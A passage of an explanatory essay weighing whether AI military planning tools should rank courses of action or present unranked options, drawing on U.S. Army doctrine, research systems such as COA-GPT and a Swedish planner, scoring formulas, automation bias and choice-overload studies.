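# Should AI planning tools rank courses of action, or leave the recommendation to the military staff?

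## How a military staff reaches and gives its recommendation

An AI planning tool is software, often built on a language model, that drafts, tests or compares military plans for the officers who advise a commander. Such tools can produce many candidate plans in seconds, and their designers have to decide whether to show the user a ranking, a single recommendation or an unranked list. In the United States Army, official guidance (doctrine) requires a group of officers to compare the candidate plans and tell the commander which one they prefer. A tool that ranks plans or recommends one does part of this work for them.

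The commander has the authority to decide what a unit does and is responsible for the result. The staff are officers who analyse, plan and advise for the commander but do not have that authority. They work in sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics, plans and other fields, under a chief of staff or, in smaller units, an executive officer. Most of their planning concerns courses of action (COAs). A COA is one complete way of carrying out a mission, detailed enough for the staff to test and compare with others. If a brigade is ordered to seize a town, the main attack might go up the river road in one COA and across the high ground to the north in another, each with its own units, artillery and supplies.

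### From mission to wargame

The U.S. Army plans using the seven-step military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply doctrine and critical and creative thinking so that commanders can decide well. The steps are receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval and orders production. This account of the steps follows the Army's field manual FM 6-0, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), as amended in 2016.

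In mission analysis the staff works out what the higher headquarters wants, what forces and time are available, and what the enemy is likely to do. It also drafts the evaluation criteria it will later use to compare the COAs. The manual's worked example uses simplicity, maneuver, fires, civil control and mass (the concentration of combat power). The commander approves the criteria at the mission analysis briefing, before the staff has developed any COAs. This order makes it harder for the staff to pick a COA first and then choose criteria that favour it, although the staff may still refine the criteria while it develops the COAs.

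The staff then considers only the COAs that meet the screening criteria. Each must be feasible with the forces at hand, carry acceptable risk, suit the mission, be complete, and differ in substance from the others. The last criterion rules out three versions of one idea, which matters more once software can produce variants with no effort.

COA analysis consists mostly of wargaming, in which the staff plays each COA through against expected enemy actions to find its weaknesses. The logistics officer checks whether supplies and movement times can support the COA, the fire support officer checks whether artillery and other fires can, and the personnel officer looks for manning shortfalls. The staff records the strengths and weaknesses of each event and the reason for each action, to use when comparing the COAs. By the end, each section knows something about each COA that the other sections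 do not.

### Comparison and approval

Each staff member begins the comparison by listing the advantages and disadvantages of every COA from the perspective of their own speciality. The manual gives an example of two COAs for a division, neither of which is better on every count. COA 1 keeps the main attack clear of major terrain obstacles and leaves room to manoeuvre, but the attacking units meet stronger resistance at the start. COA 2 protects the flanks of the main attack and lets the supporting units turn quickly to restoring civil control in a nearby town, but it may force the division to commit its reserve early. Many staffs then score the COAs in a decision matrix, a table of ranks and weights, though the Army warns them not to rely on it alone.

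The staff looks for the course of action (COA) with the highest probability of success. The Army allows it to judge success against the enemy's most likely COA, the enemy's most dangerous COA, the most important stability task, or the most damaging environmental effect. The selected COA should also pose the least risk to the force and the mission, position the force well for later operations, leave subordinates as much initiative as possible, and provide the most secure environment for civilians. These aims can conflict. A COA that does well against the enemy's most likely COA may fail against its most dangerous one, and a cautious COA may limit subordinates' initiative. Somebody has to judge which aims matter more in each case, and any ranking includes that judgement, whether officers or software produced it.

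Under the manual, the staff compares the COAs, chooses the one it favours and recommends it to the commander. If its members cannot agree, the chief of staff decides which COA to recommend, so a staff that follows the manual always recommends one.

The staff gives its recommendation at the decision briefing, where the commander decides. The briefing covers each course of action the staff considered, with its assumptions, a summary of its wargame, and its advantages and disadvantages, including risks. This gives the commander the material to overrule the recommendation. Where officers significantly disagree over the recommendation, the staff should inform the commander and, if necessary, discuss the disagreement.

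The recommendation does not bind the commander, who may select the recommended course of action (COA) or a different one, modify a COA, or reject them all. If the commander rejects them all, the staff starts COA development again. If the commander modifies a COA or proposes a new one, the staff wargames it and returns with the results and a recommendation, so staff officers must give an opinion even on the commander's own idea. After approving a COA, the commander states how much risk is acceptable, and must get the higher commander's approval for any risk that might endanger the higher commander's mission. The staff then turns the COA into an order, which the commander also approves.

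The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), or FM 5-0, superseded several chapters of FM 6-0, including the one on the decision-making process. Stenson (2022) reported in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* that the Army had moved its main planning material into this separate manual. The wording on recommendations given above dates from 2016, and where it differs from the November 2024 edition of FM 5-0, the 2024 edition governs. In Harrell's (2026) *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on how divisions plan in large-scale combat, staffs still develop, analyse and compare COAs and brief the commanding general for approval.

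### What staffs do under pressure

Staffs often do less than the manual asks. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, finds that planners struggle to select a course of action (COA) because they are used to producing a directed COA "with two throwaways". The directed COA is the one the commander has already told the staff to develop, and the other two fill out the briefing. A staff that works this way knows which COA will win before the comparison begins, and its recommendation adds little to what the commander already thought.

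Harrell reports a different shortcut. In most of the large command-post exercises that Army trainers observe, divisions skip COA analysis entirely and publish a conceptual plan without wargaming it. This is partly because planners typically get one working group a day for both COA development and COA analysis, although the analysis can't start until the COAs are finished. Staffing is also thin, with nine authorised posts in a division's plans cell and five in the cell that refines plans for the next fight. Harrell estimates that a properly staffed plans cell needs about two days for the whole process, and calls completing it every day unrealistic, especially for multiple COAs.

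When time is short, the U.S. Army manual lets commanders limit the number of COAs, choose one without waiting for a detailed briefing, or wargame a COA mentally and just confirm the decision to the staff. The staff's formal recommendation, which is part of the full process, can therefore be skipped.

An AI planning tool that drafts courses of action (COAs) faster would help a staff that now pads its briefing with throwaway options, because the staff could present real alternatives instead. Faster drafting alone would not help a division that skips the wargame, and it might make matters worse, because each additional COA adds another plan to test. A tool that also tests and compares COAs would ease that burden, but it would bring the software closer to the judgement that doctrine assigns to the staff.

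### Joint, Marine Corps and NATO planning

The U.S. combatant commands use another model besides the Army's rule. These commands sit above the Army's own formations, direct forces from several services in a region such as the Pacific, and answer to the Secretary of Defense and the President. Their planners use a joint process with much the same sequence as the Army's. An older chapter of joint doctrine that the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy assigns as reading goes from planning initiation through mission analysis and COA development to COA analysis and wargaming. But joint doctrine also calls for the commands to provide several feasible options that civilian leaders can weigh against diplomatic and political aims.

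A combatant commander who must present several options can still argue for one. But the emphasis differs from the Army's, partly because a division commander and staff share a mission and approved criteria, so the staff can say which COA serves them best. A president choosing among military options may not yet have decided what the operation is for, and planners who ranked the options before then would have to guess at its aims.

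Marine Corps teaching gives the commander a more central role in the comparison. Marine Corps University's *Overview of MCPP*, a course module on the Marine Corps Planning Process, has the commander evaluate all the COAs against set criteria, compare them with one another and select the best. The summary in the university's *COA Comparison and Decision* has the commander and staff work through the input together before the commander decides. Neither passage includes a separate step in which the staff names its preferred COA. However, course narration is weaker evidence than doctrine, and Marine staffs may well recommend a COA in practice.

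The evidence for NATO is more limited. The handbook of CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited centre for cooperation between military forces and civilian bodies, sets out a tactical planning process that also starts with receipt of mission. It tasks civil-military officers with helping commanders understand the civil side of the operating environment and with contributing to the COAs. These tasks show that staff officers advise the commander during planning, but not that they must name one preferred COA, which the Army manual requires.

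### Four kinds of output

An AI planning tool designed for any of these processes can present its results in four ways.

| Output | What the user sees | What remains for the staff |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | A single COA, with or without reasons | To accept it, change it or develop alternatives |
| Ranked list | Several COAs in a stated order of preference | To check the order and the priorities behind it |
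| Unranked option set | Several COAs with no stated order of preference and no recommended choice | To compare the COAs and form a preference |
| Shortlist with a hidden selection rule | Several COAs that survived a cut, with no account of how the software made it | To compare the survivors without knowing what is missing |

A single recommendation looks most like the staff's own product, but the staff recommends one course of action (COA) after showing the commander the others. Software that displays only one COA leaves the commander without the information needed to disagree with it. A ranked list keeps the alternatives in view, but it can mislead the commander about how much better one COA is than another. A list that shows only the order looks the same whether the top two are almost equal or far apart.

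An unranked set of options can look the same on screen as a hidden shortlist. Suppose that software generates 2,000 courses of action (COAs), keeps the three with the lowest predicted casualties and shows them side by side in no order of preference. The staff can choose freely among the three, but the software has already applied a priority that the commander never approved. The staff never learns of a slower COA that would have held more ground, or one with more casualties that would have ended the fighting sooner. A human staff also discards COAs, but it uses screening criteria that its members know and can explain to the commander. If the software discloses its rule, the shortlist is no longer hidden and becomes an openly screened set.

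Some of the argument over these outputs concerns two errors of judgement, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency of the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgements. A planner who first reads a COA that uses two battalions may find a three-battalion COA excessive, but may have found it normal had it come first. Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an officer accepts a route that the software recommends despite the latest report that the bridge is down.

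Anchoring and automation bias can occur separately. A chief of staff who announces a favourite at the start of a meeting can anchor everyone in the room without any computer involved, so anchoring is as much a hazard with human recommendations as with a machine's. Whether heavy reliance on a tool counts as automation bias depends on the tool's accuracy, and an officer who nearly always follows a highly accurate one may be relying on it to the right degree. Leaving the options unranked removes the most obvious thing to defer to, a declared favourite, but one option must still appear first, and readers may infer a preference that nobody stated from an option's position, length or wording.

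### AI planning tools in 2026

The most prominent project is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on June 25, 2026, and still has to develop, test and field. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), describes a set of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into "clearly presented options" for commanders within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on the Palantir command software that underlies the Pentagon's existing Maven Smart System, and on technology for coordinating agents from a newer firm, Lumbra.

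The announcement does not specify whether the options are ranked. "Clearly presented options" could mean a ranked list, an unranked set or a shortlist produced by a hidden rule. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That assurance covers the final choice, but not how the system selects which findings become options, how many it shows or which it shows first. Through each of these steps, software can influence a choice that a person formally makes.

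Not all of these options are COAs in the doctrinal sense, either. The announcement focuses on targeting, where an option may be only a target and a means of striking it, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the network will also support operational planning. An option that software produces within seconds of a new intelligence report can hardly have been through mission analysis, screening and a staff wargame.

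Outside observers have raised doubts about the agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, that language models perform a limited number of operations for each token (a short piece of text) and so must fail on tasks that need more computation than their tokens allow. This limit applies to a given number of tokens, and a system can do more computation by using more of them or by handing the calculation to a simulation. The same report includes a more practical worry from a defence intelligence security official with no direct part in Agent Network, who said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible. If a headquarters cannot track its agents' performance,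 it has no good way to judge how much weight to give their options.

Research systems do more of the staff's work, and their developers describe more openly how they do it. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for the Swedish Defence Research Agency that supports a mechanised battalion during combat. The software starts from an initial set of COAs with estimated outcomes, generates thousands of alternative actions, and searches for COAs that do better. The estimates are based on unit composition, force ratios, the type of attack or defence and expected rates of advance, and use battle outcomes from field manuals. The software generates and evaluates COAs at the same time, so earlier results guide which ones it tries next, and it revises its proposals as the fighting develops. The decision-maker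 receives several COAs after the software has rejected a great many others. Officers would need to know the scoring method to see how the software had narrowed the options and to ask whether the manuals' figures suit the present enemy.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design, not a fielded tool, that covers the whole planning phase: mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis and COA decision. It defines COA decision as selecting the most effective COA while minimising risk. In the Army's process, the commander makes that selection and the staff may only recommend. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army officer writing on AI in the military decision-making process, wants AI to enhance human decision-making, not replace it. A tool that recommends one COA or lists several could meet that standard, provided the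 officers who receive its output still compare the COAs themselves.

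## The case for AI tools that rank options and recommend one

On one view, an AI planning tool should compare courses of action for the staff, recommend the best one and give the reasons, as the staff does for the commander. Army officers expected this of one another long before they had computers.

### Completed staff work

The U.S. Army calls this standard completed staff work. Its best-known statement is a memorandum that Colonel Archer Lerch drafted for the Provost Marshal General, the head of the Army's military police. The *Army and Navy Journal* published it on January 29, 1942, before President Truman took office and before General MacArthur's headquarters in the Southwest Pacific existed, though others later credited the idea to one or the other.

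Lerch (1942), in *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, tells staff officers to study a problem until they have "a single proposed action", the best of all those they considered, and to present it so completely that the chief need only approve or reject it. They should work out the details with other staff officers, not with the chief. Lerch wanted to spare the chief half-formed ideas, long memoranda, badly prepared oral briefings and the questions that inexperienced officers tend to ask when a problem is hard. Lerch conceded that this might mean more work for the staff officer, but said it gave the chief more freedom.

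Lerch's rule is stricter than the Army's planning manual. Lerch expected most finished work to be a single document ready to sign, without comment, whereas a staff at a decision briefing shows the commander every course of action (COA) it considered. Both end in a recommendation, and the same reasoning can apply one level down, between the software and the staff. A planner who receives ten COAs and no preference still has to choose among them, which is the hardest part of the job. Lerch's approach has the subordinate do more work so that the superior does less. That trade looks better when the subordinate is a machine, because the extra work takes minutes of computing rather than a night of an officer's time.

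### The time it takes to test a plan

A staff can quickly have more courses of action than it has time to study. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to set up a wargame, 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn and 30 minutes for each further turn. A turn consists of an action, the enemy's reaction and a counteraction, and covers roughly 6 to 8 hours of fighting for a brigade or 8 to 24 for a division.

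One COA played for three turns therefore takes 120 to 150 minutes. Three COAs take 6 to 7.5 hours, and ten take 20 to 25 hours. Even if the staff reused a single set-up for all ten, it would need more than 15 hours. In the Army's example, a staff has three hours for the whole analysis, and the Army calls wargaming three COAs over multiple turns in that time "ineffective". These totals cover only one enemy COA. To also test its plans against the enemy's most dangerous COA, a staff would have to play every turn again.

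AI can also speed up the wargame, which weakens the argument somewhat. On November 12, 2025, two groups of 16 officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College wargamed with a language-model agent that worked out the result of each move. According to *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, an account in Small Wars Journal by instructors and students there, the groups completed nine turns in under three hours, at 15 to 25 minutes a turn. Teams working by hand completed two at most, though the gain per group may be smaller than it looks because nine is the total for both groups. The table applies both rates to COAs played for three turns each, and its right-hand column leaves out set-up time.

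| COAs | By hand, on the Army's 2020 figures | At the college's 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 2.5 hours | 45 to 75 minutes |
| 3 | 6 to 7.5 hours | 2.25 to 3.75 hours |
| 10 | 20 to 25 hours | 7.5 to 12.5 hours |

At the faster rate, a staff could test three COAs in a morning, which would be a large improvement for divisions that now skip the wargame. Testing ten would still take most of a day, and a tool can draft hundreds. Software could simulate all of them without the staff, but the officers would then be reading scores instead of working through the fighting.

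A person or a tool therefore has to shorten a long list of courses of action (COAs) before the staff analyzes it. Under Army doctrine, the commander already does this after the staff briefs the COAs it has developed, selecting or modifying the ones that go forward to analysis. A commander can review three COAs this way, but not 300.

If the software shortens the list of COAs by merit, it has already ranked them in two tiers, those it keeps and those it discards. Screening for feasibility and acceptable risk doesn't rank the plans that pass, but hundreds may pass. A random draw also avoids ranking, but it is as likely to discard a good plan as a bad one. The staff could ask for only three COAs, but then the model makes the selection while drafting, and nobody can inspect the alternatives it didn't write.

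Because staffs have limited time, a tool with a long list of options needs a rule for shortening it. But a staff with a free morning could wargame the last three options itself, so limited time alone doesn't justify having the tool rank them. To justify that ranking, supporters need to show that the tool's scores are worth seeing.

### How existing tools score a COA

The Army's C5ISR Center, which develops command, communications and intelligence technology, was working on a recommender several years before language models could draft plans. In *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process*, Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) describe a prototype meant to address the limits of wargaming by hand, which leads staffs to consider very few courses of action and leave many assumptions untested. C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights* (2021) describes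 how the center's Artificial Intelligence Course of Action Recommender works. The user sets the objectives and priorities and enters a plan, and the software tries out alternatives in a simulation of ground combat and graphs their performance against the commander's original.

The user can watch a playback of the simulated battle for any of the alternatives before deciding whether to trust it. C4ISRNET reported that the system had found improvements in commanders' plans over the previous year. But the simulation covered only land combat, and the center's engineers said accurate models of cyber and electronic warfare were very hard to build. A plan that depended on jamming the enemy's radios could therefore score lower than it deserved.

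COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, brought language models into the planning process. Its first version listed options and then scored the one the user chose. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, excerpts from doctrine, the mission, the terrain and a list of the forces on each side. It produced several courses of action within seconds. The user picked one and refined it with written comments. The software simulated and scored the plan only after the user had approved the final version.

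The simulation ran in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced across a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit that retreated across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. After human feedback, the best version of COA-GPT scored an average of 3.4% below a human expert. The expert controlled the units throughout the game, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Under these rules, a plan that loses four more units than another but destroys five more scores 10 points higher, though a commander with no replacements coming might well prefer the plan with fewer losses.

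The laboratory has since turned COA-GPT into a testbed and took it to the Army's Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) quotes the testbed's program manager, who says leaders can use it to "generate and compare" options. The announcement gives no scoring method. It lists generative AI's effect on the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs as a subject for future research.

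Of all these systems, the Swedish one has the most fully documented ranking. Schubert and colleagues use it to place a battalion's platoons in 14 possible engagement areas to stop an enemy advance. Sixteen distinct platoons could take up about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> different arrangements, far too many to simulate, so the software starts with 256 varied ones and repeatedly alters the better ones. With ten platoons it examines about 4,500 arrangements, which takes seven or eight minutes on twelve processor cores. It plays out each arrangement as a series of battles, taking losses from U.S. Army planning tables, and calculates a value that is better the lower it is:

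value = enemy strength remaining + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

A strength of 1.0 corresponds to one fully capable armoured battalion. Stopping a breakthrough carries the most weight, followed by limiting one's own losses and then destroying the enemy. The simulation leaves out terrain and weather, and the enemy platoons follow fixed routes however the battle develops. The best arrangement has therefore been tested against only one enemy advance, on featureless ground.

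Schubert and colleagues' software groups similar plans, ranks the groups by their best plan and displays the top ten groups. They argue that a commander who sees only the single best plan can only accept or reject it, and may end up ignoring the system altogether. They also chose not to show the ten best plans individually, because these might be nearly identical. For each group, the software shows its rank, the average number of platoons in the main areas, and a colour for how well its best plan does. The colours also show how far apart the groups are.

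*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* describes a 2026 South Korean design that would wargame each friendly COA against the enemy's most likely one, then recommend a COA based on its probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The software would also have to explain how it reached each result and in which phase of the battle an advantage appeared, which would make its output close to a staff recommendation with reasons.

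Vidra and Kanhai (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, score plans for both sides. Their small benchmark, COA-Bench, gives each plan a synthetic quality score and an advantage score against an opposing plan, and checks its coherence against rules inspired by Army doctrine. It also measures how far a pair of plans is from a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. This measure addresses a weakness of the Swedish simulation, since a plan that works only against a fixed enemy loses its value once the enemy can respond.

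The six tools in the Air Force's DASH experiments with AI-drafted courses of action were research systems, and none was ready for planning staffs to use in operations when Breaking Defense (2026) reported on the experiments.

### Why show the ranking?

Once a tool has scored its COAs, hiding the scores deprives the staff of useful information. In the Swedish results for seven platoons, the software sorted its arrangements into 51 groups, only two of which contained any arrangement that stopped the enemy. If the display of the top ten had no ranks or colours, officers would see ten plausible deployments and would not know that eight of them had failed to stop the enemy in the simulation. They might find this out by wargaming, but at two hours or more per COA they probably wouldn't get through the list.

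In principle, seeing another estimate should not, on average, harm someone who weighs evidence well, because they can give a poor estimate little or no weight. But real officers are subject to anchoring and automation bias, and may give it too much. The case for showing the estimate therefore depends on how accurate the tool is and how officers respond to it.

Staff can also challenge a visible ranking. Suppose the Swedish software compares two plans. Plan A lets a tenth of a battalion through and leaves the defender with half a battalion, while plan B stops everyone and leaves the defender with a tenth of a battalion. Without the constants, which are the same for both plans, the formula is 1.1 × enemy strength remaining − 0.2 × own strength remaining. Plan A scores 0.11 − 0.10 = 0.01 and plan B scores 0 − 0.02 = −0.02, so plan B ranks first because its score is lower.

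A commander who needs the battalion again tomorrow might object to losing so much of it to stop so few. If the staff raises the weight on its own strength from 0.2 to 0.3, plan B moves ahead, scoring −0.03 to plan A's −0.04. The officers now know that the choice depends on how much they value their own force, and they can ask the commander how much weight to give it. If the software had used the same formula to discard plan A and shown only the remaining plans, nobody would have known that the choice depended on this weight.

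Inspection also reveals plain mistakes. Vidra and Kanhai found that their benchmark stored each scenario's description without using it, so the description had no effect on the plans the software generated. They corrected the fault. At the Command and General Staff College, officers checked the agent's results after each turn and raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of enemy missile salvos. The staff groups' comparisons of courses of action included weighted scores, such as 8 out of 10 for tempo and 7 out of 10 for sustainability. An officer who thinks the sustainability score is too high can ask about specific factors such as fuel.

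Numbers can mislead even when everyone can see them. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on what can be counted, citing the use of enemy body counts to measure progress in the Vietnam War. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the counts didn't capture the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. COA-GPT awards points for destroyed units, which could lead to a similar mistake. Publishing the formula lets critics see that it rewards destruction and leaves out morale, but a busy staff may simply choose the option with the highest score.

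The reasons a tool gives for its ranking must also be the ones that produced it. Officers can recalculate the Swedish score by hand from the simulated losses. But if a language model ranks three COAs and then writes a paragraph defending the one it ranked first, the paragraph may be persuasive without explaining the choice. The staff can argue with that paragraph, but they have much less to check than they do with the Swedish score.

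### Do many options overwhelm people?

Another common argument for a recommendation is that long lists overwhelm people choosing from them, which psychologists call choice overload. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from consumer research, not military planning.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of offering more options was virtually zero, but results varied widely. Some experiments found strong overload, while in others people did better with more choice. By contrast, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants and found a significant effect once they took account of four factors: the complexity of the options, the difficulty of the task, people's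 uncertainty about their own preferences, and the goal of the decision.

The two findings are compatible because an average near zero can include both situations where more options hurt and situations where they help. The four factors help to tell these apart. A staff comparing COAs faces complex options and, usually, a difficult task under time pressure, both of which should make overload more likely. But the commander has already approved the evaluation criteria, so the staff should be more certain of what it wants than a shopper is.

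Staffs also have to explain their choice at the decision briefing. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, summarised earlier experiments by Scheibehenne and colleagues, most of which showed no choice overload. Where overload did appear, the only relevant factor that increased it was the need to justify the choice. This may also apply to military staffs, but the participants were students, and their task was different from defending a scheme of manoeuvre to a general.

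The experiments are also limited in what they measured. Chernev and colleagues list satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice and the likelihood of switching to another option, none of which shows whether people chose a worse option. An officer may feel less confident after looking at ten COAs than after three and still choose a better one. Delay is the most relevant of these measures, because a staff that puts off its choice leaves subordinate units less time to plan.

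Choice overload is therefore only a modest argument for ranking. The time needed for wargaming is a stronger one, because testing ten courses of action by hand takes 20 hours whether or not the officers feel overloaded. Grouping similar plans, as the Swedish system does, would also relieve much of the burden without recommending one.

### Does doctrine reserve the recommendation for the staff?

Army doctrine gives the duty to recommend a course of action (COA) to the staff, and software is not a member of the staff. But the staff can still consider a machine's opinion when doing that work. The Army's 2020 guide describes computer-aided modelling and simulation as the most sophisticated form of COA analysis, useful for the quantitative data it gives decision-makers. Staffs also already score COAs in decision matrices. A ranking from an AI tool can be one more input of this sort.

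Lerch's memorandum supports this reading but also limits it. Its final test is whether staff officers, in the chief's place, would sign the paper and stake their professional reputation on its being right. If not, the work is unfinished and they must take it back. Software has no reputation to stake, so its output cannot pass until an officer has examined it and is willing to vouch for it.

A staff can apply this test when it receives the tool's first choice together with the alternatives, the scores and enough time to test the leading candidates. An officer who forwards the tool's first choice without reading it has not done completed staff work in Lerch's sense, even if the document looks polished. The tradition does not support a tool that sends its recommendation straight to the commander, because no officer has applied the test.

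## The case for AI tools that list options without ranking them

Opponents of ranking think an AI planning tool should stop before comparing courses of action (COAs). The software would draft several distinct COAs, discard those that fail the screening criteria, and present its findings on the rest in no order of preference. The staff would then wargame the remaining COAs, compare them and recommend one, as Army doctrine already requires. This approach uses the software where staffs are weak, in producing real alternatives, and leaves the judgment to the officers who know the unit, the ground and the commander.

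An unranked list can still show how each option performed. Officers looking at the Swedish deployments need to know which ones failed to stop the enemy in the simulation. A tool can print that result beside each plan, or it can remove the failed plans under a rule the commander has approved and leave the rest unranked.

Shortening a long list without ranking is harder. The tool could group similar plans, as the Swedish system does, and show one from each group in no particular order. But it would still need a rule for picking the plan from each group. If it picked the one with the best score, it would have ranked the plans within each group, and the staff should know that.

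### Options that open a discussion of risk

Some commanders would rather receive options than an answer. In *What Are My Options?* (2024), Lt. Col. Terron Wharton, an Army battalion commander, writes that as a captain he thought a staff officer's job was to work out and present a solution. His superiors kept responding coolly, and he now believes they wanted options that would let them talk through risk. In his account, commanders set requirements, assign resources to meet them, and accept the gap between the two as risk. That risk may be to the force, whose soldiers may be killed or injured, or to the mission, which may fail partly or entirely.

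A commander's tolerance for risk can change during an operation. Wharton might take more risk to the force in the first phase than in the second, and almost none with artillery and other fires, because they set the conditions for the manoeuvre. A single finished plan fixes all these levels of risk at once. Wharton wants commanders to choose at several points and build an approach from their choices, so his options can be parts of a plan as well as complete courses of action.

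This would complicate the software's job. Three options for each of three phases make 27 possible plans, and the risk of a plan is not simply the sum of the risks of its parts. In Wharton's example, a commander may tolerate some risk in maintaining equipment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, but not when the unit is about to use that equipment in a live-fire exercise. A tool that offered parts of plans would have to test whatever combination the commander chose.

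Wharton advises staffs to show every option that meets the commander's screening criteria and to suggest "sets of options", each with its points of risk, its opportunities, ways to reduce the risk and an overall risk assessment. If the commander prefers another combination, the staff should be ready to show its cumulative risk. Wharton's approach lets staffs share their views, but it seems to clash with the expectation, in the Army's manual and in Lerch's memorandum, that a staff will name the action it prefers. His advice is closer to joint doctrine, under which combatant commands give civilian leaders several feasible options.

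A commander who reads three overall risk assessments can easily rank the sets by risk, so this falls short of a neutral list. Wharton's advice is also based on one officer's experience and is meant for staffs, not software. If it were applied to an AI planning tool, the software would supply the options and the officers would assemble the suggested sets.

### How a ranking depends on the commander's priorities

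A sample decision matrix in the U.S. Army's FM 6-0 shows how easily a change in priorities can reverse a ranking. The staff ranks the courses of action on each criterion, with 1 as the best, and multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight. The course of action with the lowest total ranks first overall.

| Criterion | Weight | COA 1 | COA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maneuver | 2 | 2 | 1 |
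| Fires | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Civil control | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mass | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **11** | **10** |

COA 2 wins by one point. It is better on simplicity, maneuver and fires, whose weights total 4, while COA 1 is better on civil control and mass, whose weights total 3. If the weight on civil control rises from 1 to 2, the COAs tie at 12. If it rises to 3, COA 1 wins with 13 against 14, since the lower score is better. The result changes with the importance given to restoring order in the town, even though the enemy, terrain and plans stay the same.

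Under the manual, the chief of staff makes a first estimate of the weights during mission analysis, and the commander adjusts or approves them. Supporters of ranking would say that a tool should use the approved weights. But the commander approves them before the staff has developed any COAs, and the U.S. Army notes that judgements about the weights often change once a staff examines the COAs closely. Some commanders may discover how much they care about the town only when they see a plan that neglects it.

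The Army treats the decision matrix as only a partial basis for a solution. It tells planners to avoid drawing conclusions from a quantitative analysis of subjective weights, and says that comparing courses of action on each criterion is probably more useful than comparing their totals. A tool could follow this advice by showing the scores for each criterion and leaving out the totals.

Adding up ranks causes further trouble once software starts adding plans. A rank does not record distance, so COA 2 gets the same credit for being slightly simpler as it would for being far simpler. The order can also depend on which other plans are in the table. Suppose the tool contributes a COA 3 that is worse than COA 1 on every criterion but better than COA 2 on civil control and mass. With the original weights, the table becomes:

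| Criterion | Weight | COA 1 | COA 2 | COA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Maneuver | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fires | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Civil control | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mass | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **11** | **13** | **18** |

Adding COA 3, a plan nobody should choose, moves COA 1 ahead of COA 2 even though the commander's priorities have not changed. This happens because COA 3 pushes COA 2 down to third place on two criteria. A tool that measured each COA on a fixed scale would avoid this fault, but one that copied the staff's usual matrix would produce a ranking that depended partly on which poor plans it had happened to generate.

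### What a score leaves out

Gallitelli objects to what COA-GPT's scores measure, so better arithmetic would not resolve his objection. He argues that the plan that destroys the most enemy units may score best even when an envelopment would exploit gaps in the enemy's position and avoid needless attrition. The casualty figures count each loss equally, even the loss of a leader. They also leave out the will of the enemy and the civilian population, and the long-term consequences of the fighting.

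Gallitelli also objects that the scoring assumes a fully observable world in which every action has a clear and measurable effect. A plan could work perfectly in the simulation and fail on a real battlefield, where reports are wrong and units get lost. He expects the scores to seem more objective to commanders and staffs than they are, leading them to underestimate factors that can't be measured.

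He still calls numbers indispensable for working out whether a force is large enough for its task. A staff could accept his criticism while using predicted losses as one fact among several. The criticism also applies to a tool that lists options without ranking them if it uses such scores to choose the list, because the staff may never see an envelopment that the scores undervalued.

### Evidence instead of an answer

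In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller describes how a tool can help people decide without recommending anything. In what he calls evaluative AI, the software gives evidence for and against each possible answer, and the user chooses which answers to examine and makes the decision.

Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, but the vote didn't test which friend helps people make better decisions.

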